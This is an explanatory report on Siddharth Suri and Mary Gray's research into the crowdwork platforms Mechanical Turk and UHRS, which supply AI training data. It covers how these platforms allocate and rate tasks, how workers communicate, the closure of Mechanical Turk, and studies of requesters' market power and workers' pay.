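# Siddharth Suri on platform design in the labor markets behind AI training data

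## How Mechanical Turk and UHRS allocate, rate and pay for work

Siddharth Suri is a computational social scientist at Microsoft Research. He and his colleague there, the anthropologist Mary L. Gray, wrote *Ghost Work* (2019), a book about people in the United States and India who do small paid tasks online. Many of these tasks feed AI systems. Workers label pictures to train image-recognition software, or judge whether a search result is useful. Gray and Suri (2019) call it ghost work when software routes such tasks to people and the public thinks the finished service is automated. Their main argument, in *Ghost Work Reader's Guide* (Gray and Suri, 2019), is that the builders of a labor platform set the terms on which people work by deciding how workers find tasks, who judges the results, how workers are paid and whether they can talk to one another.

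Suri came to the subject as a buyer of this labor. For years he had run behavioral experiments online, many of them on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a public market for small paid tasks. He knew little about the participants because the platform didn't show customers workers' age, gender, location or work history. Gray had been asking other customers what they knew about the workers, and the answers ranged from "I don't know" to "Why would I want to know that!?" Gray and Suri began their joint study in 2013, and over five years their team collected more than 200 interviews and tens of thousands of survey responses. At an event on the book, Suri described what they studied as a platform where "someone can come and post a job" and someone else can do it for pay, according to Fordham Law News.

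Gray and Suri compared four platforms. MTurk and Microsoft's Universal Human Relevance System (UHRS) are marketplaces that list tasks and leave workers to find them. LeadGenius, a start-up that researches sales leads, and Amara, a nonprofit that captions and translates video, organize their workers. In *The Crowd is a Collaborative Network* (2016), Gray, Ali and colleagues say they wanted a range, from "hands-off" markets to platforms that invest in contact between workers. In their book, Gray and Suri add that MTurk set the norms for later platforms, and that UHRS represents the internal systems that every large technology company maintains. They think their findings from all four probably hold across the on-demand economy. They also use the four cases to argue that design makes a difference, but the sample is awkward for that purpose because a captioning nonprofit and a picture-labeling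 market differ in their products, customers and required skills as well as in their design.

Microsoft owns UHRS and employed both Gray and Suri while they studied it. This probably helped the team survey 684 UHRS workers and interview 33 in India, which outsiders would have struggled to do on an internal system. It also means that the main account of UHRS comes from employees of its owner. They did publish criticism of UHRS, for instance that it left workers guessing about account suspensions. But their detailed analysis of market power, *Accounting for Market Frictions and Power Asymmetries in Online Labor Markets* (Kingsley, Gray and Suri, 2015), covers only Amazon's platform.

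### One task on Mechanical Turk, from posting to payment

Amazon opened MTurk in 2005 and closed it on September 30, 2026. The name comes from an eighteenth-century chess-playing automaton with a human player hidden inside.

An application programming interface, or API, is the list of commands that one program accepts from another. Programmers normally use an API to make a computer do something, but MTurk's API let them give work to people. A customer's software could post a task, collect the answer and pay for it without anyone at the customer's firm having to deal with a worker. Amazon called the customer a requester and one unit of work a HIT, short for "human intelligence task".

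Gray and Suri illustrate the link to AI with a search company that wants its image search to recognize a "camelback" couch, one with a curved back. The company needs at least a few hundred correctly labeled pictures of such couches. A classification algorithm can then check whether the shapes in a new picture match the pictures labeled "camelback" better than they match the others. The labeled pictures are the training data, and people have to do the labeling.

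Suppose the company has 300 pictures to label and posts one HIT for each. It sets the reward, the number of workers who should answer each HIT, how long a worker may hold one, and a deadline for the whole batch. Requesters often put the same question to several people and keep the majority answer, which filters out some mistakes. With three workers per picture and five cents per answer, the company pays $45 for 900 answers, plus Amazon's commission. According to Wikipedia's *Amazon Mechanical Turk*, the commission was at least 20 percent in April 2019, which would add $9 or more.

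A worker signed in, looked through a list of HITs and clicked "Accept & Work" on one. Each HIT went to the first qualified person to claim it. Justin, a stay-at-home father in the book who fitted tasks around his two sons' preschool and naps, had seconds to claim a job before someone else took it. Joan, an MTurk worker in Houston, had to keep refreshing her search results to land new tasks. Many requesters were American firms that posted during American business hours, so workers elsewhere had to adjust their schedules to catch the tasks.

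When Justin accepted a HIT, a timer started. If it ran out, the HIT went back on the list for other workers. He had at most two sentences of instructions, and he did not know what a camelback couch was. He says he spent "an enormous amount of time on Google" looking up such terms before he could answer. He was paid for the answer, not for this research.

After a worker submitted a HIT, the requester decided whether to approve it. According to Amazon's *FAQs* for workers, in a version from shortly before July 30, 2026, requesters had 30 days to approve or reject a HIT, and if they did neither, it counted as approved. Workers were paid only for approved HITs. Kingsley and colleagues note that requesters could reject work without giving a reason and sometimes kept the answers anyway. Under Amazon's rules, everything a worker submitted belonged to the requester. Amazon took no part in the decision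 and described the site in its terms of use as a "venue" for requesters and workers. Workers could dispute a rejection by writing to the requester through a form, which passed on their name and e-mail address. Amazon warned that some requesters did not check their messages every day.

In the couch example, a requester who rejects 90 of the 900 answers saves $4.50 in rewards, and no third party checks whether those answers were wrong. If the requester rejects answers that differ from the majority's, a rejected answer may be correct and come from the only worker who knows about couches.

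Requesters need some way to reject bad work because they are buying from strangers. Amazon capped the number of HITs a worker could do in a day partly to stop people from answering with scripts. The bigger problem is that workers have no way to appeal a rejection. In a national survey that Gray and Suri ran with the Pew Research Center, 30 percent of people doing ghost work reported not being paid for work they had done. This is not a rejection rate for MTurk, because it covers ghost work in general and does not separate rejected tasks from late payment or fraud.

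The form in which workers received their approved earnings depended on their country. During the study period, Amazon paid cash only to workers registered in the United States and India. Everyone else received credit to spend at Amazon. Indian workers received their cash payments as paper checks in the mail, and several told Gray and colleagues that their towns had no bank where they could cash one. By mid-2026 the rules had loosened somewhat. American workers could choose between a bank transfer and an Amazon gift card. Workers abroad could take gift cards, and those Amazon deemed eligible could have their money sent to a US bank account and use an outside service to convert it to local currency. New workers had to wait at least ten days after submitting their first HIT before they could withdraw anything.

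Justin gave up within a month and called MTurk "exploitative". Such short stays were normal. Gray and Suri sort workers into three groups: "experimentalists", who try a few tasks and often leave; "regulars", who come back when they have time; and an "always-on" group, who treat the platform as a full-time job. They estimate that the always-on group makes up roughly a fifth of workers and does about four-fifths of the tasks, though they say the exact split varies by platform. An open market can run this way because it only needs enough people to be available when a requester posts, whoever they are.

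### Approval rates, Masters and suspension

Each approval or rejection also counted toward the worker's approval rate, the percentage of all their submitted tasks that requesters had approved. Requesters used the rate to decide who could see their HITs. According to Gray and colleagues, even a rate in the low 90s shut a worker out of most tasks.

A rejection lowers a new worker's approval rate much more than an experienced worker's. A worker with 50 approvals and 5 rejections has a rate of 90.9 percent. If requesters require 95 percent, a worker needs 19 approvals for every rejection, so this one would need 45 more approvals in a row to qualify. At a cut-off of 99 percent, the ratio is 99 to 1, and the same worker would need 445 in a row. Someone with 5,000 approvals and the same 5 rejections has a rate of 99.9 percent, which meets both cut-offs.

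And the beginner has to earn those 45 approvals on whatever tasks remain open to people below the cut-off.

New workers are also the most likely to misread instructions. Fareed, an MTurk worker in Hyderabad who supported his family from the site, told Gray and colleagues that he had more rejections when he first signed up because he did not yet know the requesters or how to follow their instructions. After each submission the site offered another HIT of the same kind, and the requester had 30 days to respond, so a worker could repeat an error many times before receiving the first rejection. If our beginner had 20 rejections instead of 5, reaching 95 percent approval would take 330 straight approvals.

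Workers could return a HIT unfinished without affecting their approval rate, and Amazon advised them to do this with tasks they could not complete correctly. But they were not paid for returned HITs, so a careful worker with an unclear task could either go unpaid for the time already spent or submit the work and risk a lower approval rate. Workers had no equivalent rating for requesters, because Amazon did not show them how often a requester rejected work.

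Besides the approval rate, Mechanical Turk had a status called Masters, which gave workers access to HITs reserved for those who held it. Kingsley and colleagues complained in 2015 that Amazon had not disclosed what it took to become a Master. In its 2026 FAQs, Amazon explains that it used statistical models to select Masters based on approval rates, time on the platform, variety of work and other data. Workers could not apply, and because Amazon gives no weights or thresholds, they could not tell how close they were to qualifying.

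Requesters could also block a worker from their tasks or report the worker to Amazon, which might then suspend the account. Workers on both MTurk and UHRS traded theories about what triggered suspensions. Gray and colleagues describe a group of young friends in Hyderabad who lived close together and discussed MTurk at their mosque, but each used a separate internet connection because they feared that sharing one would get them banned. The operators had a reason to keep the triggers secret, since publishing them would help cheats avoid them, but the secrecy also led honest workers to take precautions like these, some of them perhaps unnecessary.

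Good work did not fully protect workers either. Beginning on May 16, 2024, Amazon suspended hundreds of American workers without a proper explanation. Computer Weekly's *Amazon Mechanical Turk workers suspended without explanation* (2024) traced the suspensions to a suspected fault in Amazon's payments system. If so, they had nothing to do with the workers' answers.

### UHRS and its vendors

UHRS offered much the same kinds of task as MTurk, such as tagging images, answering marketing surveys and judging search queries. Workers browsed and claimed these tasks themselves. Anyone could apply to Amazon for an MTurk account, but UHRS workers came through vendors, outsourcing companies that recruited and managed them and handled their pay.

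Kala, the book's main example, is 43, has a degree in electrical engineering and works from a corner of her bedroom in Bangalore. She has access to UHRS through an outsourcing company that supplies staff to the platform. Gray and Suri describe her deciding whether a phrase on her screen contains adult content. She reads it aloud to her two teenage sons, who laugh at the way she says "chick flick", and together they settle on no. When she clicks her answer, the next phrase appears. Her answer, like Justin's, is a human judgment that software can learn from, and a company that wants to filter its search results needs many of them.

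Kala checks UHRS almost every day and has learned to claim tasks fast, but she can rarely find enough to fill more than 15 hours a week. Gray and Suri do not say how much of this is due to a shortage of tasks, to competition, or to her own sense of what she is qualified to do. Her vendor gave her access to the task queue but not steady hours, and she competed for tasks there much as Justin did.

UHRS workers dealt with a vendor, and this arrangement also limited what the researchers could do. On MTurk they could attach their survey to another task and pay a bonus to anyone who filled it in. They could not do this on UHRS because the vendor arrangement left no way to pay workers extra, even for researchers employed by the platform's owner. Each vendor had an internal discussion board, but workers had few other ways to see who else was on UHRS. When Gray and colleagues asked a Bangalore worker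 they call Kali what the designers should improve, she answered at once, "open an office so that I can meet my co-workers!" Kali's age, family and jokes match Kala's.

Gray and colleagues suggest that vendors might benefit workers, because a company that manages a stable group of people could train and mentor them in ways that a platform dealing with independent contractors could not easily do under current labor rules. They do not measure this benefit. They also do not report what Microsoft paid the vendors, how much of that reached the workers, how UHRS scored a worker's accuracy, or whether someone who lost access could appeal to the vendor or to Microsoft, all of which would help in comparing UHRS with MTurk.

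The two workforces were fairly similar in age and education. Gray and Suri report that nearly 80 percent of UHRS workers and 77 percent of MTurk workers were between 18 and 37. More than 85 percent of UHRS workers had at least a bachelor's degree, compared with almost 70 percent of MTurk workers. The workforces overlapped, since three-quarters of MTurk workers also did on-demand work on other platforms, including UHRS. It would therefore be hard to explain differences between the platforms by saying that only one attracted capable people.

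This account describes UHRS between 2013 and 2019. The platform's vendors, pay and rules may have changed since.

### The closure of Mechanical Turk

In 2018, Amazon tried to recast MTurk as a data-labeling tool for AI developers, as part of its SageMaker machine-learning products. MTurk stopped accepting new customers on July 30, 2026. The Decoder's *Amazon sunsets Mechanical Turk, the original "Artificial Artificial Intelligence"* (2026) reported at the time that existing customers could continue using the service, but without new features. In late August, Amazon announced in a banner on the MTurk homepage that the whole service would close on September 30.

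Amazon gave no specific reason for closing Mechanical Turk. The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) found no company statement beyond the banner, which mentioned only a regular assessment of its services. TechRepublic's *Amazon Mechanical Turk to Shut Down Sept. 30 After 21 Years* (2026) noted that AI systems had begun to take over some of the simple tasks that MTurk once sent to people. That may well be part of the reason, but Amazon has not confirmed it. Workers learned of the decision about a month before the closure. Tech Policy Press' *Mechanical Turk Is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026) described them as spread across more than 200 countries.

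According to Amazon's *Closure FAQs* (2026), requesters could still approve or reject finished work after Mechanical Turk closed. They had until October 30, a month after workers submitted their last HITs, and Amazon approved whatever was left. Workers originally had until the same day to confirm how they wanted to receive their remaining earnings, but on November 12 Amazon extended the deadline to November 30. Workers who missed the new deadline have to go through customer service.

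Amazon named no successor to MTurk in these notices. It also offered workers no way to transfer their approval rates, which some had built up over years, to another platform. Workers' transaction histories stay online until January 28, 2027.

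## What interviews, surveys and mapping tasks found about worker communication

Amazon gave MTurk workers no chat, message board or directory, and many customers assumed that each worker worked alone. Gray and Suri's team did not initially plan to measure collaboration, Kaiser reports in *Extensive crowdsourcing study reveals surprising results in reversal of platform design assumptions*, an article on Microsoft's website. Workers kept bringing it up in interviews, and the researchers then used surveys and specially designed tasks to find out how common it was.

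### The field study and its totals

Gray and colleagues drew on 1,364 completed surveys from workers in India and the United States on the four platforms, and on 118 interviews in India. They interviewed 62 workers from MTurk, 33 from UHRS, 21 from LeadGenius and 2 from Amara. Interviews lasted one to three hours, mostly in people's homes, cafés or parks, and the researchers spent much of their working week with a core group of 40 participants. They found some interviewees through the survey and others through worker referrals and contacts on worker forums. Referrals and forums lead to people who already know other workers, so the interviews are a good way to learn how workers help one another, but not how many of them do.

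Other accounts of the project give larger totals, mainly because the team kept collecting data. Kaiser reports 2,762 surveys, 138 interviews in India and 52 in the United States. In *More Than Money*, Chen, Suri and Gray (2019) explain that 2,762 people agreed to take the survey and 1,729 of them gave complete, valid answers. Both papers report 451 respondents from MTurk, but the UHRS survey stayed open until July 2015, and its respondents rose from 684 to 1,144. In their book, Gray and Suri use the 1,729 surveys to analyze why people do this work. Their figure of "tens of thousands" of survey responses probably also includes answers from the mapping tasks described below and from other experiments.

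The survey dates are harder to reconcile. Gray and colleagues say their surveys ran between July 2013 and July 2014, but Chen and colleagues say the UHRS survey started in September 2014.

### Accounts, task tips and shared work

Many Indian workers needed help before they could do a single task. Joseph, a 22-year-old in Kerala, applied for an MTurk account, but Amazon rejected his application because his identity papers showed an old address. He bought an account from an agency, but it was soon suspended. He then found a man on Facebook who no longer used his account. Joseph worked through this account and gave the man 20 percent of the earnings. The man deposited Amazon's paper checks and transferred Joseph's share to his bank. Joseph kept about 20,000 rupees a month, then worth $330.

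Joseph considers the man a "work friend" but pays a fifth of his income for an address and a place to cash checks. The approval rate he earns also goes to someone else's account.

Workers also vouched for the platform itself. Kumuda, a computer trainer, had lost money to fake outsourcing firms before she found MTurk, and her friends trusted the site because she had tried it. About a quarter of the MTurk workers surveyed in each country had found the site through a friend.

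Once they had accounts, workers passed on tips about tasks. Fareed, the MTurk worker in Hyderabad, had about 150 Facebook friends who told each other about good work. Some of his closer contacts would ring him and hang up before he answered, a free signal to open MTurk at once. Before working for an unfamiliar requester, Fareed asked on Facebook whether anyone else had done so and had their tasks approved.

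The browser add-on Turkopticon let workers check requesters on a larger scale. *Turkopticon* (Irani, 2025) describes how Irani and Six Silberman created it in 2009 so that workers could read each other's reviews of requesters while choosing tasks. At its peak, 20,000 workers a month used it. One of its later organizers, Sherry Stanley of West Virginia, wasted two or three days on transcription tasks that looked well paid but took far too long. She eventually found a Facebook group with a daily thread of good tasks, which felt to her like having "an office crew of sorts". A smaller group that broke away from it grew to more than 2,300 members.

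In *Being A Turker* (2014), Martin, Hanrahan and colleagues analyzed posts on Turker Nation, a forum popular with American workers, and found workers looking for reputable requesters and better-paid tasks.

The forums were less useful for putting pressure on Amazon. Moderators set the rules, many forums had split from others after quarrels, and some workers were afraid to discuss organizing because others might turn on them. Irani had hoped that sharing reviews would lead workers to organize, but concedes that after ten years it had not.

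Some workers collaborated on the tasks themselves. Poonam and Sanjay, a married couple who worked on UHRS from home, admitted a little sheepishly that they handed each other tasks they felt unsure of. Poonam took language tasks, such as judging search queries, and Sanjay, who also worked at a graphic design and print shop, took the visual ones.

Gray and colleagues nevertheless found relatively little collaboration on UHRS, and they suggest that separating workers by vendor may help explain this. This is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by comparing vendors that put workers in touch with vendors that did not. Vendors may also have answered questions themselves, which would have given workers less reason to ask each other. Separation by vendor would also have little effect on help from a spouse, or from teenage sons like Kala's.

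The team surveyed workers on the four platforms about what they typically did when they did not understand a task's instructions. About 5 percent said they asked on a forum or blog, and about 5 percent said they asked a friend or relative who did similar work. The combined 10 percent is low for a workforce said to depend on collaboration, but because the question was about typical behavior, it would not count workers who asked for help only now and then.

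### The 2014 location task

In April and May 2014, the team paid MTurk workers 25 cents to mark their location on a map, which took less than a minute. The team then showed them the locations of the last 500 participants, each shifted slightly for privacy, and asked how they had found the task. The task drew 4,856 responses in 35 days. Of these, 41.3 percent came through online forums and 36.0 percent through a search on MTurk. The rest came from workers who had heard from a friend, were following the requester, had found the task some other way or declined to answer.

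The responses came in bursts. Most eight-hour periods had 50 workers or fewer, but a few had more than 200. On days with over 100 workers, 55.4 percent of them came from forums, compared with 21.8 percent on quieter days. In the forums' archives, the researchers found posts about their task that matched most of the big spikes. They are cautious about cause and effect, but the posts very likely produced much of the traffic, since the workers said they had come from a forum.

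The 41.3 percent figure is probably too high for MTurk as a whole. The task paid 25 cents for less than a minute's work, or more than $15 an hour, and workers used forums to share well-paid tasks like this. They would have had less reason to post about an ordinary picture-labeling task. Gray and colleagues acknowledge that their numbers may depend on the task. They also treat this traffic as evidence of widespread collaboration, though one worker can post a link and hundreds can follow it without talking to each other.

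### The 2015 network task

In *The Communication Network Within the Crowd*, Yin, Gray, Suri and colleagues (2016) tried to find out which MTurk workers talked to each other. Their task ran on MTurk in August and September 2015, paid $1 and took about ten minutes. Each worker chose a nickname and answered questions about their background and their experience on MTurk. They then paused to swap nicknames with any other workers they knew, however they liked. Finally, they saw a map of the network so far and could add a link to another worker by entering that person's nickname. For each link, they reported how they usually talked with that worker and what they talked about.

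The nickname worked much like a password, so a worker could not easily claim a link to a stranger. It also meant that nobody had to reveal a real name or an Amazon ID. Workers who added a link could see whatever the other person had chosen to share with contacts, which gave them a reason to take part. The researchers did not pay extra for links, to avoid encouraging workers to add people they rarely spoke to.

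The task drew 10,354 workers, which Yin and colleagues consider close to a census of those active at the time. Only 1,389 of them, or 13.4 percent, had a link to anyone, and they had 5,268 links among them. The median connected worker had two links, but one had 321, which suggests that this worker's nickname was posted on a forum rather than shared only with acquaintances. The largest component, a group whose members are all connected directly or through others, had 994 workers. The next largest had 49, and 117 components were just pairs.

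Forums held the network's largest component together. Almost 90 percent of all linked pairs of workers talked on forums, and most of them talked nowhere else. Workers on the Reddit forum HITsWorthTurkingFor talked almost only about which tasks to do, while those on Turker Nation and in Facebook groups formed tighter circles and talked more about other things, including their daily lives.

Workers outside the United States made up 12 percent of participants and were slightly more likely than Americans to have a link (16.0 percent compared with 13.1 percent). Among linked pairs of international workers, 76.7 percent used one-on-one channels such as instant messages, phone calls or conversations in person, while 91.1 percent of linked American pairs used forums. The international workers' use of one-on-one channels fits what the interviewers heard in India, where Fareed's friends used missed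 calls and others talked at their mosque. The interviews and the network task mostly describe different people, so we can learn little from friendships in Hyderabad about how a largely American group of 994 workers formed.

Language and hostility may have contributed to this split. Gray and colleagues report that American forums often ostracized Indian workers, and that workers with weaker English could not fully use discussion boards. Workers still talked to each other, but because Amazon provided no communication tools, they depended on forums that other workers had built and could exclude them from.

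Connected workers also reported better records on MTurk, as these figures from Yin and colleagues show.

| | Workers with a link | Workers without a link |
|---|---|---|
| Average approval rate | 98.6% | 97.4% |
| Masters status | 11.4% | 6.9% |
| More than a year on MTurk | 54.9% | 45.9% |
| Use at least one forum | 83.0% | 55.5% |

Workers without a link had, on average, 2.6 percent of their tasks rejected, compared with 1.4 percent for connected workers. A difference of this size can decide which tasks a worker sees when requesters require an approval rate of 95 or 99 percent.

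Yin and colleagues state that their data cannot show whether links between workers cause success. Tips about good requesters may well prevent rejections. But workers who have been on MTurk for longer have also had more time to make contacts and to make up for early rejections. People who take the work seriously are also more likely to do it well and to join a forum. Researchers could separate these explanations by introducing some newcomers to a forum at random and comparing their later records with those of other newcomers.

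The network data do not support Gray and Suri's stronger claim, in their guide to the book, that what unites the most successful workers is "their ability to lean on one another". If we count Masters as successful, the percentages above imply that about 160 of them had a link and about 620 did not.

Connected workers also tended to find the network task sooner. Yin and colleagues speculate that, in the extreme, connected workers might use up the best-paid tasks before isolated workers hear of them. They could not observe this in their study, because each worker could do the task only once and it stayed open for weeks. It is more likely with a limited batch, such as 300 couch pictures, where a few fast workers can take most of the tasks.

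### How far the crowd is a network

Gray and colleagues conclude that crowds are self-organizing networks, not "collections of independent workers". However, 86.6 percent of the workers in the network task had no reported link to another worker.

The true share of workers with contacts was almost certainly higher than 13.4 percent. For a link to appear, both workers had to do the task and swap nicknames, and at least one had to enter the other's nickname, all for no extra pay. A worker whose only contact skipped the task counted as unconnected. More than half of the workers without a link used a forum, where they could pick up tips even if they knew nobody well enough to swap nicknames. The task may also have raised the figure somewhat, since the researchers admit it could have prompted workers to talk for the first time.

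The measured size of the network therefore depends on whether we count forum use or reported contacts. About 59 percent of workers in the network task used a forum, while 13 percent had a contact with another worker that at least one of the two reported. It seems that most MTurk workers could get information from other workers, but far fewer had anything like colleagues.

Suri (2016) made a narrower claim in an August talk, *The Collaboration and Communication Networks Within the Crowd*. He said that "the most active crowdworkers" are not independent, but granted that a large percentage of workers appear to be. This claim is easier to defend, and it could matter a good deal to requesters because a small always-on group does most of the tasks. If the connected workers are also the always-on ones, a small minority of connected workers could be supplying most of the answers a requester receives.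 The network task does not show whether they are, because the researchers asked workers how long they had been on MTurk but not how many hours they worked or how many tasks they did.

### Shared answers in training data

Communication between workers matters to requesters because, in the couch example, keeping the majority answer of three workers filters out mistakes only if the workers do not all make the same ones.

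Suppose three workers each judge whether a picture shows a camelback couch, and each is right 80 percent of the time. If they judge independently, the probability that all three are right is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51.2 percent, and the probability that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 38.4 percent. The majority is therefore right 89.6 percent of the time, and the company gets about 31 wrong labels in 300.

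Now suppose that two of the three workers always agree on an answer before submitting it, so they can always outvote the third. If their shared answer is right 80 percent of the time, the company gets 60 wrong labels, no better than if it had paid one person. The company also can't easily notice the problem, because two matching answers look like confirmation.

Workers can make their answers less independent without meaning to cheat. Two people who follow the same forum advice about an unclear instruction may make the same mistake on every picture. If Poonam and Sanjay both received the same search query and Sanjay passed his to Poonam, the customer would get two answers from Poonam instead of one from each of them.

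But talking can also improve answers. Kala thought her sons were more qualified than she was to recognize adult content, and she may well have been right. In the couch example, if two workers discuss a picture and their joint answer is right more than 89.6 percent of the time, the company gets more accurate answers than it would from three workers who don't confer. It still loses information about how much people disagree, which it may want when asking, for instance, whether a phrase is offensive.

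Neither mapping task measured how often workers shared answers, and Yin and colleagues mention answer sharing only as a possibility. Their participants talked mostly about tasks and requesters, and a tip that a task pays well does not tell anyone how to answer it. Gray and colleagues say that training data and survey responses require independent answers, unlike finding sales leads or checking addresses. They add that separating UHRS workers by vendor may make it easier to monitor tasks that require individual work.

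Workers can be a skewed sample even if they never discuss their answers. Linked workers tended to live in the same country, have similar experience on MTurk and prefer the same kinds of task, so a post on one forum can fill a batch with similar people. The requester might notice only a sudden rush of answers. In the location task, forum users supplied over half the responses on busy days and about a fifth on quiet ones.

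## What market data and pay experiments show about power and wages

Tips from other workers could lead someone to a better task, but the requester had already set the pay. Kingsley and colleagues argue that MTurk's design gave requesters market power, so they could pay less than if they had to compete hard for workers. Their argument was partly a reply to researchers who had found in several experiments that paying more on MTurk didn't produce better work. Some people concluded from this that the site attracted bad workers, but Kingsley and colleagues blamed the market.

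### The 2015 argument about market power

The argument starts from an information asymmetry: requesters knew much more about workers than workers knew about them. Requesters could check workers' approval rates, while workers had to spend time finding out which requesters to trust. People looking for an ordinary job also search without pay, but they then earn a wage for months or years. An MTurk task might last a minute, and then the worker had to search again.

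Turkopticon, the browser add-on with reviews of requesters, made this search easier. But it could not recover lost pay or repair an approval rate, and it relied on workers to act against their own interests, because writing a review takes time and a good review sends rivals to the same scarce, well-paid tasks. EAAMO Bridges' *Online Labor Markets II* (2017), the notes from a seminar with Suri as guest speaker, covers research on this problem by Alan Benson, Aaron Sojourner and Akhmed Umyarov.

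Requesters also set the reward before any worker saw the task, and it was the same for everyone who did the task. A worker who wanted more could only look for another task or leave the site. Kingsley and colleagues think fixed rewards led to poor matches, since requesters could not offer good workers a higher rate. They slightly overstate the limit on pay, because requesters could add a bonus after approving the work.

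Using a copy of MTurk's listings from August 8, 2014, Kingsley and colleagues calculated that 10 percent of requesters had posted 98 to 99 percent of the tasks. They inferred that workers had few ways to earn money outside this group.

This figure is weaker evidence than it looks because it covers a single day and counts tasks, not money. The largest batch had 39,588 tasks. At one cent each, they would have paid about $396, the same as 396 one-dollar surveys, but would have added a hundred times as much to the task count.

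Ten percent of requesters may be a large number. In an earlier study, the busiest 0.1 percent accounted for 30 percent of activity, and according to the seminar notes, that group was roughly 10 to 50 requesters. On that scale, 10 percent would be 1,000 to 5,000, though fewer would have been active on any one day. Suri said at the seminar that the concentration was unsurprising but gave requesters power over wages. Kingsley and colleagues concede that they cannot show that requesters systematically paid workers less than their work was worth.

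### How much workers responded to pay

Suri later tried to measure this power with three co-authors, including the economists Arindrajit Dube and Suresh Naidu. *Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) estimates MTurk's labor-supply elasticity, the percentage change in labor offered to an employer when that employer changes pay by one percent. In a competitive market this elasticity is high, because an employer who cuts pay loses workers to rivals. If few workers leave, the employer has monopsony power and can pay less than a competitive wage.

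This approach does not depend on how many requesters there are. Dube and colleagues point out in conference slides from July 2018 that a few requesters might post most of the tasks simply because they are more productive.

The team first used MTurk's listings. Between January 2014 and August 2017, their programs and an earlier one recorded about 645,000 batches of tasks and how long each stayed on the site. If workers care about pay, better-paid batches should fill and disappear sooner. In a simple comparison, they stayed up longer, probably because well-paid tasks also tend to be longer or harder.

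In their 2018 working paper, Dube and colleagues addressed this with a method called double machine learning. One model predicted each batch's reward from its description, size, time limit, requester and other details. A second used the same kind of information to predict how long the batch would stay up. The researchers then checked whether batches that paid more than predicted also disappeared sooner than predicted. They did, but paying 10 percent more shortened a batch's time on the site by only about 0.8 percent, an elasticity of 0.08.

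The models could adjust only for task differences that appeared in the listings. The programs also missed batches that filled within minutes, which may have included the well-paid tasks that workers rushed to after seeing them on forums. Experiments avoid both problems because researchers assign pay at random.

Dube and colleagues reanalyzed five pay experiments. Suri had co-authored two, including *Running Out of Time* (2018), a study of flexibility in online work written with Ming Yin and Gray. In two of the five, researchers offered workers who had finished a small task the chance to do more at a randomly chosen rate. In the other three, a requester posted a simple task and asked who wanted to hear about future work. The researchers randomly divided those who said yes into groups and showed each group the same new task at a different pay rate. Workers saw the task among MTurk's ordinary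 listings and could not see the other groups' versions.

| Task | What workers decided | Pay | Workers | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing text | Whether to do more | 10 to 25 cents | 328 | 0.23 |
| Tagging pages of the 1850 census | Whether to do more | 5 to 15 cents | 5,184 | 0.05 |
| Spotting differences | Whether to take a new task | 50 cents or $1.50 | 600 | 0.05 |
| Classifying product reviews | Whether to take a new task | 3, 4 or 5 cents | 1,800 | 0.07 |
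| Listing uses for a brick | Whether to take a new task | 0, 5 or 25 cents | 338 | 0.12 |

In the product review experiment, 357 of 600 workers took the task at 3 cents and 371 of 600 at 5 cents. More than half of the workers who were offered nothing for the brick task did it anyway, and offering 25 cents raised the share only to 69 percent. Three of the five estimates of workers' response to pay are too imprecise to rule out no response, but even the upper ends of their margins of error are below 0.3.

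The weighted average of the five is 0.14. In a 2018 Good Authority interview (*Online labor markets may look competitive. They aren’t*), Naidu explained that a 10 percent raise would therefore attract only 1.4 percent more workers. In a competitive market, he said, the same raise might double or triple the number of workers.

The three experiments with new tasks probably understate the response somewhat, because their participants had already asked to hear about more work, and such people may accept almost any price.

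The reason workers respond so little to pay matters for Suri's argument about design. Workers could not sort tasks by hourly pay and knew little about requesters. If this is why they ignored better offers, a different design could help. But if workers like some tasks more than others, requesters would keep much of their power even on a better-designed site. In the working paper, Dube and colleagues favor differences in taste as the main explanation, since MTurk had many requesters and listed their tasks in one place, but they add that poor information may make the problem worse. Naidu put more weight on design in the interview, blaming "an array of small, seemingly inconsequential design decisions" for making suitable work hard to find.

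### What the elasticity implies for wages

A simple model shows how little a requester should pay when workers barely respond to pay. Suppose that one more completed task is worth p to the requester. Economists call this the task's marginal product. The requester pays a wage w, and the number of workers who accept is proportional to w^e, where e is the elasticity. The requester's total gain is then proportional to (p − w) × w^e. This is largest when e × (p − w) = w, which gives:

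wage = marginal product × e/(1 + e)

With an elasticity of 0.1, the wage is 0.1/1.1, or about 9 percent of marginal product. Suppose each couch label is worth 55 cents to the search company. According to the formula, the company should pay 5 cents and keep 50. Paying 10 cents instead would lower its profit, because its gain per label would fall by 10 percent, to 45 cents, while only about 7 percent more workers would accept.

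The 9 percent is the model's prediction rather than a measured wage, because Dube and colleagues did not observe what any task was worth to its requester. In an appendix from October 2018, they show that the formula holds for requesters in a hurry. A patient requester would pay even less, because a task that one worker turns down stays on the list for the next.

Earlier versions of the study estimated that pay was less than 20 percent of productivity (in the working paper) or less than 12 percent (in the slides). The working paper's model sums workers' responses to a first offer and to an offer of further work, which makes the total elasticity larger and the gap between pay and productivity smaller.

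Requesters may well pay more than the formula implies, because it assumes that they use their power fully and that pay does not affect the quality of the work. Dube and colleagues found some evidence that requesters use their power, since the kinds of task with higher elasticities also offered more money per minute allowed. However, this comparison covers only six kinds of task, and the time a requester allows is a poor measure of how long the task takes.

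Reported earnings were low too. Gray and Suri write that Joan, the MTurk worker in Houston, made roughly $40 in an average ten-hour day, even with years of practice. That is about $4 an hour, a little over half the US federal minimum wage of $7.25. But her earnings can't confirm the formula. If $4 were 9 percent of her marginal product, an hour of her work would be worth about $44 to requesters. That is possible if a large company uses her labels many times over, but only the requesters could know how much her work is worth to them.

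### When better pay improves the work

At the 2017 seminar, Suri rejected the idea that MTurk workers were simply bad at the work. He said his team's interviews had shown that they were intelligent and managed to make money on the internet, which many people can't do. He thought they had no incentive to do better work because everyone got the same pay for the same task.

Suri had already tested what happens when workers do have an incentive. In *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) offered 1,000 MTurk workers a base pay of 50 cents to proofread an article with 20 planted spelling mistakes. One group was offered no bonus, a second got a $1 bonus regardless of performance, and a third got the $1 only if they found at least 75 percent of the typos that other workers had found. The researchers also guaranteed about half of each group the 50 cents if they found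 at least one typo. The rest had no such guarantee, as was usual on MTurk.

Among workers without the promise, those who had to earn their bonus found an average of 1.3 more typos than those offered no bonus. An unconditional bonus also raised the average by 1.3. Higher pay therefore improved work on this task, though the conditional bonus costs less because not everyone earns it.

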